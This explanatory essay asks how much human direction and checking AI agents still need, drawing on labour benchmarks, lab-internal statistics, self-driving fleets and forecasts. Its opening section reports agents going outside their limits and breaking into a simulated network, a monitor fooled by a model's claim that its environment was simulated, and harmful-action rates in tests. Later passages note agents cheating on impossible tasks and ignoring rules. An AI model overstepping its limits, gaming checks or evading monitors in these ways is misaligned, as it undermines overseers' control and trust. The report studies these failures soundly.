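Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) shows how quickly those abilities have grown. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of part of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Given only an objective, the agents formed hypotheses, tested them and devised new techniques, much as the best systems do in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than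 AISI had intended, so the result doesn't show that they could break into any real company. The test was authorised, but an agent that had gone outside its limits could use the same skills, and limits that only worked because earlier models couldn't get past them would no longer hold.

It is also harder to write adequate rules for an agent that handles new situations better, because people can forbid only the methods they think of. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI attributed its July incident to an agent's persistence in pursuing the objective it had been given. A persistent agent that is also good at finding new methods is more likely to find one that nobody has forbidden. Monitoring may not make up for gaps in the rules. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

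Better generalisation could also help a model understand what people want in situations they never described. In Anthropic's simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a separate test, adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning. The incidents don't show that the models had secret long-term aims. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research by four leading models.

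It is difficult to know how far such improvements extend. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one, and AISI's simulations also drew on earlier incidents. Both can now detect failures like those of 2026, but AISI says that how to detect failures no earlier model has shown is an "urgent and open technical question".

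## How much human work do present systems still need?

After the security incidents of 2026, people at Anthropic and AISI wrote new tests for the failures they had just seen. Much of the human work behind AI systems is similar work, in which someone notices a situation that a system handles badly and writes material that makes it familiar. The rest comes during use, when people have to give the system tasks, check and repair the results, and sometimes take over.

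### Who writes the practice material?

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions, its researchers reported in 2022. The contractors wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000. A year later, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons between answers for its model Llama 2. In January 2023, *Time* reported that workers in Kenya took home less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

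As models improved, ordinary readers could no longer correct them on many subjects, so developers began paying experts. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers building financial models for $150 an hour. Mercor, which recruits such experts, said that month it was paying more than 30,000 contractors over $1.5 million a day in total, at an average of about $85 an hour. That is roughly 17,600 hours of work a day, or 2,200 full-time jobs, so most of the contractors must have worked only occasionally.

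Agents trained by reinforcement learning also need somewhere to practise, which developers call an environment. Suppose a company wants its agents to learn how to return goods to online shops. Somebody has to build a copy of a shop, with invented customers and orders, so that the agents can't disturb a real one. Somebody also has to write the tasks, such as returning a pair of shoes in the wrong size, and a program that checks the shop's database for the correct return. Then a person should attempt each task to confirm that it is possible and that the agents can't pass the check without doing the work. This last step is easy to neglect, but it matters because impossible tasks can lead agents to cheat, as in the July attack on Hugging Face.

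In interviews Epoch AI published in January 2026, people in the industry said a single task typically cost between a few hundred and a couple of thousand dollars. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This evidence is limited to one supplier's claims about itself, some interviews and a leaked plan, and no developer publishes its total. It still shows that the leading companies were willing to pay a great deal for human work of this kind.

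Developers automate some of the human work. An ordinary algorithm solved Bhatia's practice puzzles, and in 2022 Anthropic replaced many human judgements about harmful answers with a model's judgements based on written principles. But someone still has to write the principles, or think to include some easy puzzles.

A company pays for a practice environment once, however many people use the model afterwards, but someone has to check an agent's work every time it does a job. A system could therefore take a lot of human work to build and very little to use, or the reverse.

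### Thirty-eight finished projects out of 240

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of how often an agent can do a whole job without help. The test uses real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and people compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

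The test took a lot of human work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* counts 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the professionals' time at more than 6,000 hours, so the average project took about 25 hours and was worth $600.

When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent automated six of its 240 projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that about eight months later, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) The 15.8% figure represents 38 projects, and with a sample this small its 95% interval runs from about 11% to 20%.

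Better models account for only part of the increase. The testers also gave the agents better software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

The automation rate doesn't measure how much time an agent saves. A floor plan that needs ten minutes of correction counts as a failure, just as a useless one does. Successes are also limited evidence, because each project starts with a brief that somebody has already written. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that an agent could do a freelancer's whole job. The freelancer also has to find the client and work out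 what the client wants.

On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success was flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed for a project. METR's time horizons rest on the opposite pattern, which holds in programming, where agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Agents finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but failed at quick jobs such as writing down the notes of a piece of music. The kind of work evidently matters more here than the amount, so a manager can't decide what to delegate just from how long a job would take a person.

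### Can an AI system do the checking?

Human marking is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety and its partners built an automatic judge, an agent that opens the human's and the AI's work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. They set its threshold using four older models, for which human markers had accepted an average of 3.3% of projects, then tested it on two newer ones.

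| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, the judge accepted about 43 projects and people accepted 15, so about 28 or more of the judge's approvals were wrong. The judge made these errors because its threshold suited the mistakes of older models, while newer models produced work that looked better but still wasn't good enough.

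One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A checker has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes to notice the mismatch, and using that sort of software is among the tasks agents do worst. The Center for AI Safety therefore still relies on people to measure how good the agents are. The judge is still useful for comparing models, because it ranked them in nearly the right order.

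### OpenAI's record of its own agents

AI companies have a lot of evidence about delegating everyday work to agents, because their own researchers use agents all day. They also have an interest in how that evidence looks, and the figures in this part are their own unless another source is cited.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The report also gives rates for different kinds of work, and two news reports give more, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some of the categories are broader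 than others and may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Familiarity may explain part of this pattern, since one check on a training run is much like the next. But the tasks also differ in length and in how easy it is to see a mistake, and the percentages alone can't separate these causes. The 29% matters for the future of human work on AI because people prepare agents for new situations by building environments. Agents that built them reliably could take over much of the work that now goes to contractors.

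An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains how the company measured success up to July. An AI system classified the results of researchers' sessions from their records, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures come from a similar method, they could overrate newer models, as the freelance judge did. OpenAI limited the analysis to tasks whose true outcome it could find, which should reduce the problem.

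The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and their choices may have changed as the models improved. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If researchers give it equal numbers of each, its overall success rate is 52%. If they learn to give it three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate rises to 65.5%, although the agent is no better at either. The overall rate can also understate improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI itself warns about such changes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

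In the September report, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. They might have corrected a misunderstanding or steered the agent away from a dead end. Although these tasks succeeded, nobody could have left the agent to do them alone. TechRadar adds that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

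By October, each researcher was running agents for about 46 hours per calendar day, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, according to Infobae. A researcher who spent eight hours only checking this work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. Nobody checks at that rate all day, so researchers must be reading some results quickly or not at all, or having other agents read them. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth.

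In one survey, OpenAI's staff said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their AI agents for three months. But the staff still supplied most of the main ideas. Researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers described ideas that came from conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, but the post-training and safety-monitoring researchers again named only people's ideas.

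### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* grades how much people are involved in each kind of research task. Its scale, developed by Epoch AI, runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI does everything from identifying the problem to putting the solution into use. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 ("collaborates") does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

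Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. By definition, every task in the 26% has a human supervisor, so the figure is not the share of work that Anthropic no longer needs people for.

To calculate the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 542 entries, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how far AI was involved, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. There is no sign that using Claude to grade the contribution of Anthropic's own models was unfair, but even a small bias could change the index considerably if many tasks are near the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads".

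Automatic systems also do most of the monitoring. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions before they took effect and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system marks about 100,000 suspicious records a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a person. These checks look for dangerous behaviour, so they don't replace the researcher who reads an agent's code. But that reading has become a constraint too, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

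METR, an outside group, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and concluded in November that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), mostly because of AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remained in control and that much of the gain came from using AI as an assistant. METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had removed a lot from the published version, which makes METR's conclusions harder to check.

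Anthropic staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. Estimates like this can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the trial is weak evidence about current speeds, but people may still misjudge the time they save just as badly.

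### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Most research tasks at OpenAI and Anthropic start with a researcher who has already decided what needs doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent gets only the question. They found two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and web access. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and the original team then reviewed it.

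This design has two advantages. The answers were not online or in the training data, so the agents couldn't recall them, and each reviewer had spent months on the same question. Both reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
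| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial proposals were close to the directions the authors had taken. But they judged their own evidence poorly. They tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented negative results that meant very little as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, although they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

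Better checking alone would not have got these papers accepted. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made, but the agents usually responded by adding a caveat instead of running a better experiment. A critic had improved the freelance work, where it is usually obvious how to fix a fault in a drawing, but in research someone has to work out what a better experiment would be.

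Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. A second attempt at one paper, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way, so the fault was probably not specific to Opus 4.8. Stronger models have appeared since, but nobody has published a repeat of the test with GPT-6 Astra. Evaluating the systems also took human work. Experts spent days on the reviews, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the researchers spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' records.

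### Self-driving cars that ask for help

Self-driving taxis are the clearest example outside language models of AI systems that keep people on standby for unfamiliar situations. Waymo runs the largest such service in the United States. Its cars have no driver, but they can call a person for help remotely.

When a self-driving car meets something it can't interpret, such as a row of cones that might close either of two lanes, it sends a question and its camera pictures to a remote human assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a path on a map of the scene. The car decides how to use the information and keeps control of the steering and brakes. This arrangement suits a system that handles most situations without help, because a short delay on the line can't by itself cause a crash. It depends on the car detecting that it needs help.

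How many people are needed depends heavily on who counts as support staff. In November 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had about 1.5 workers for every car, counting its whole operations staff. Cruise told CNBC that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the cars were using remote help 2% to 4% of the time. At 4%, one assistant could serve 25 cars if no two called at once, so Cruise had only a modest margin for overlapping calls.

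Waymo gave more recent figures to Senator Ed Markey in February 2026. It had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Not all of those cars would be on the road at once, and the 70 assistants don't include the people who clean, charge and recover the cars. Even so, the cars need far less human attention than a taxi with a driver.

Averages can understate how much a fleet depends on people. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark over a large area. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, which is the correct rule. But the cars sometimes sent requests to a human assistant to confirm what they had detected, and that day a great many did so at once. Some waited in the road for a reply and added to the traffic jams, and Waymo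 suspended the service. Waymo says its cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a queue can form. Suppose a city has 1,000 cars on the road, and each needs half a minute of help every two hours. On average, about four assistants are busy:

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.5}{120} \approx 4.2.$$

If every car reaches a junction with failed traffic lights every five minutes and requests help each time, 100 assistants are kept busy. Before the power cut, a company with 20 on duty would have seemed overstaffed. Power cuts also confuse human taxi drivers, but each taxi has its own driver to deal with the problem. When a fleet shares its software and its assistants, one unfamiliar event can leave thousands of cars needing help at the same time.

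Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could pass traffic lights that had lost power more decisively. People had made this kind of event familiar to the cars, so the next power cut should require help from fewer people.

A person asked for help can also give a wrong answer. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a human assistant a question about whether the bus's warning signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

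### When does delegating save time?

Whether an agent saves human time depends on how long a task takes, how long it takes to check the result and how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a person needs *t* hours to do a task and *c* hours to check an agent's attempt. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails, the person does the task from scratch. The expected human time is

$$E = c + (1-p)\,t.$$

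For a three-hour task with a half-hour check and OpenAI's success rate of 46%, this gives 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours, a saving of 29%. Delegating saves time whenever *E* is less than *t*, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{t}.$$

In this example, the agent is worth using if it succeeds more than one time in six, so even an agent that fails most of the time can be useful if its work is quick to check. The table assumes the same three-hour task and half-hour check for some of OpenAI's other success rates, although those rates cover tasks of various lengths.

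| Kind of work | Success rate | Expected human time | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.13 hours | 62% |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 2.45 hours | 18% |
| Code that runs finished models | 25% | 2.75 hours | 8% |

Giving instructions also takes time. If the person needs 15 minutes to explain the three-hour task, the saving at a 46% success rate falls from 29% to 21%. But a failed attempt is often partly usable. If the person can repair it in one hour instead of starting again, the expected time is 1.04 hours, not counting instructions. A company that saves 0.88 hours of a researcher's time, as in the first example, should also compare the value of that time with the price of the run.

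At Fable 5's automation rate of 15.8%, delegating an average 25-hour freelance project saves time only if checking the result takes less than about four hours. That may not be enough, because a proper check means opening every file in the right software and comparing it with the brief. Experts took days to check the two research papers.

The calculation so far assumes that the person catches every failure. Let *u* be the share of failures that slip past the check, and *L* the hours it takes to deal with each one later. Then

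$$E = c + (1-p)\bigl[(1-u)\,t + uL\bigr].$$

If one failure in ten goes unnoticed and takes 30 hours to fix, the expected time for the three-hour task rises from 2.12 hours to 3.58, which is longer than the person would take working alone. The success rate needed to break even rises from 17% to 56%. A more careful check that took an hour and missed only one failure in a hundred would bring the expected time down to 2.77 hours, but the extra checking would use up most of the time originally saved.

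People also make mistakes that nobody notices, as the remote assistant in Austin did. Suppose the person working alone makes an equally serious mistake in one task out of 20. Doing the task then takes an average of 3 + 0.05 × 30 = 4.5 hours, including the time lost to mistakes. Delegating it, with the half-hour check that misses one failure in ten, takes about 4.3. Delegating is therefore slightly faster again, and a company that requires its agents to be perfect may reject some that would help.

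Agents tend to succeed less often at unfamiliar tasks, and their failures may be harder to notice, because the person checking has fewer similar cases to compare them with and the output may show no sign of uncertainty. A saving calculated from the average success rate of 46% is therefore probably too high for the most unfamiliar tasks and too low for routine ones. People who can tell these tasks apart in advance will save more than the formula predicts, because they can do the work themselves when using the agent would waste their time.

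## Will people still need to direct what computers do?

Current AI agents need people to set their tasks, check their work and deal with the unexpected. How long this lasts depends on why people are needed. "Need" can mean three different things here, and each kind of need would end in a different way.

| Why a person is involved | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The system can't do the job | Agents given only a research question wrote papers that expert reviewers rejected | A more capable system |
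| The system does it worse or at greater cost | GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $340 per game, while a human tester cost less than $20 | A better or cheaper system |
| People choose to keep the decision | California requires a licensed health professional to make the decision when an insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary | A change of law or of mind |

A system that handles unfamiliar situations badly may be unable to do a job, or may do it worse than a person would. Whether people should keep a decision that a system could make well is a separate question. An insurer's software might one day judge treatments more accurately than any doctor, and Californians could still want a doctor to be responsible for refusing coverage. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) summarises American laws that keep a person involved in this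 way.

### The case that direction stays human

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into stages. Researchers first invent a method such as the language model. Companies then turn it into products, some people start to use them, and eventually organisations change how they work. A better model directly speeds up only the beginning.

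Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling it. They present this as a median outcome, not a certainty. Factory work changed in a similar way when people who had made things by hand became machine operators. Part of the new work is specifying what the AI should do, which can take a surprisingly long time, as it does when commissioning software.

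*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that "normal" doesn't mean predictable. It also says it is strange that disappointment with GPT-5 won the "normal technology" thesis new supporters, since one product update is little evidence about the future of AI. By the same reasoning, one impressive model doesn't refute the thesis. Changes in what organisations produce are a better test of it than model releases.

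Their later work suggests that controlling AI agents will take effort. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter named after the essay, reports that in the test with unpublished research questions, the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to get a review and how long the paper could be.

Another argument is that people know things no system has access to. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1945 that much useful knowledge is local. For example, a shopkeeper knows that the road outside will close next week, but a distant planner doesn't. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that much knowledge is tacit, meaning people have it but can't put it into words.

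Some knowledge is so obvious that nobody mentions it. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes a question, widely shared online in February 2026, about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Of 53 models, 42 answered that it was better to walk, although the car has to be there to be washed. In a later study of six open models, the short distance influenced the answer at least 8.7 times as strongly as the purpose of the trip.

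These limits don't look permanent. Recognising a face was one of Polanyi's examples of tacit knowledge, and neural networks have learned to do it from pictures without anyone putting the skill into words. Eleven models also got the car-wash question right at the time. Agents lack local knowledge largely because they lack access to it, and a company that lets an agent read its email and stock records gives it much of what Hayek had in mind. Knowledge that nobody records is harder to provide, because a system has nothing to learn it from.

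Choosing and framing problems may be the work most likely to stay with people, but it involves both a skill and a right to decide. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to shorten its waiting times. The agent could propose shorter appointments, fewer follow-up visits or delaying routine operations. Predicting the effects of each is a skill, and AI systems may become very good at it. Deciding which patients should be worse off is up to the hospital and the people it serves, even if the agent asks them what they prefer.

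OpenAI reported in September 2026 that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its research agents produced. This is only weak evidence that people supply the direction, because the amount of text is a poor measure of how much direction the agents provide. A decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code for the project may run to thousands of lines.

### The case that it is temporary

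In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI says it reached the first target on time. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, and in October the company's agents completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

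OpenAI's target for 2028 is an AI researcher that works under human supervision, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said people should still set the goals. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he also expected something like a whole research lab in a data centre, with a handful of people doing what once took a large organisation. He called the resulting concentration of power unprecedented in some ways. If he is right, very few people will direct what computers do.

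*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described much faster progress. In it, AI systems match the best human programmers by March 2027 and are far beyond people in nearly every field by the end of that year. In December 2025, the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

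Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, joined four others in July 2026 to call for a slower approach to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as wanting its development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". So even these forecasters think that when it arrives depends partly on what people decide.

The best argument on this side is probably how quickly earlier limits fell. In January 2026, OpenAI's Kevin Weil said he didn't think models were ready to make a groundbreaking discovery, according to The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*. By the end of November, Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 had risen from under 1% to 100%. That month, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might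 arrive within a year if trends continued, and added that they might not.

However, most of the limits AI has overcome were on tasks with a clear test, and no program can confirm that a research direction was wise. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing directions. One of them, who works on pretraining, was far from sure that this advantage would last, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

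### Slower forecasts

Many experts have expected a much longer wait. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap shows how much such forecasts depend on the wording of the question.

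The survey's instructions excluded cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Its questions were about whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Both dates are therefore about ability and cost, not about when people would give up decisions they want to keep. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022, and all the answers predate the results of 2026.

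In April 2025, the AI researcher Ege Erdil expected that remote work would not be fully automated until about 2045. He argued that jobs require many abilities that models still lacked, and that past advances had depended on enormous increases in computing power. Such increases can't continue at the same rate for long after 2030, because they would take up too much of the world economy. This argument is mostly about the 2030s, so the successes of 2026 don't refute it, though they show that a great deal can happen before then.

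According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, a growing number of researchers see language models as a dead end and want new designs. If they are right, progress could stall well before full automation, even if it stays fast until then.

### When most of the work is automated

Automating most of a job may speed up the whole job much less than one would expect. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

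$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computer programs in 1967. Suppose a project takes ten hours, and AI does nine hours of the work ten times as fast. Those nine hours shrink to 54 minutes, but the rest of the work still takes an hour, so the whole project takes 1 hour 54 minutes, which is only about five times as fast.

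| Share automated (*f*) | AI ten times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When *f* is 90%, even infinitely fast AI makes the project only ten times as fast. The same formula gives Gwern's limit on a process that waits for human checks, where the checks are the part that doesn't speed up.

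*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 programmers to compare those who had adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not. It measured coding activity by counting commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. Tools that complete lines of code raised activity by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

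These gains shrank on the way to a finished product. MIT Sloan reports that the number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%. (Quartz (2026) gives 20% for releases and 741% for lines of code, from the same study.)

Amdahl's law can account for this. An increase of 180% means coding went 2.8 times as fast, and releases became 1.3 times as frequent. The formula gives these numbers if coding made up about 36% of the work of a release:

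$$\frac{1}{0.64 + 0.36/2.8} \approx 1.3.$$

On that estimate, releases would rise by only about 56% even if coding took no time. The estimate is plausible, because programmers also decide what to build, review each other's code, test it and fix what breaks. But this is a weak test, because some value of *f* would fit almost any result in which releases rose less than coding. Agents may also save their changes in smaller pieces, which would exaggerate the increase in coding.

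Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, more of one would be useless without more of the other. At 0.25, a 10% fall in the price of AI relative to human effort would lead teams to use only about 2.5% more AI for each hour of human work.

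They also looked at four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not increase. One explanation is that AI made apps cheaper to build without making it easier to know which ones people want. Another is that people have limited time for apps, in which case total usage would have stayed flat however good the new ones were.

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that *f* can rise. The programmers in the study used AI mostly for coding, but later agents may also test, review and release the software. If *f* rises from 90% to 99%, the limit rises from ten to 100, and at 100% there is no limit. In a small example from OpenAI in 2026, several teams had held regular sessions to help researchers with technical problems, but attendance fell as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

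The last few percent may also be the hardest. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. But computing power can be a bottleneck too, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) mentions. An experiment that occupies 10,000 chips for a week takes a week whether a person or an AI designed it. So Amdahl's law can explain why progress is slower than the best demonstrations suggest, but it doesn't show that people will always do the remaining work.

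Human work also won't necessarily shrink as *f* rises. If AI does 90% of each project and a company completes ten times as many projects, its staff work as many hours as before. They spend those hours on the parts that AI can't do, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. This depends on there being demand for ten times as many projects, and the app marketplaces suggest there may not be.

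### Should people hand over decisions that AI could make well?

In November 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies publicly debated whether people should keep authority even when AI systems are more competent. Early that month, Altman wrote that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence and that this requirement should limit AI progress, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

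According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees close to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed people would and should safely hand over authority to AI systems. Anthropic disputed the report, which relied on unnamed sources. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had also rejected the idea of giving AI control over society.

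Amodei called the claim that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd". In his reply, which NDTV Profit reproduces in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he distinguishes governing people from doing tasks. He doubts the claim, always made by supporters of autocracy, that it makes faster or better decisions than democracy. Even if it were true, he argues, people shouldn't give up legitimacy and self-determination, and the same applies to government by AI. His argument doesn't depend on AI's weaknesses, so better generalisation wouldn't undermine it.

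He welcomed automating tasks with AI that drives cars, designs drugs or writes whole programs, but thought society might want to slow some uses to protect jobs. He also wanted limits on AI that builds its own successors, because it could improve faster than people can control. His reasons here do depend on the systems, and one is that researchers may not be able to trust an AI's work on AI safety. That worry is easy to understand after the incidents in which agents went outside their limits.

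It can be hard to separate carrying out tasks from governing. Suppose a city lets an AI agent schedule its building inspections. The schedule determines which tenants wait longest for help with a dangerous building. If officials approve every schedule without reading it, the agent makes those decisions in practice, even though the officials keep formal authority and nobody voted to hand it over.

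Competition makes such a drift more likely. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" and thinks it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations succeed by giving more of themselves over to technology. A company that waits for a person to approve each decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned against both accidental and intentional transfers of control, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

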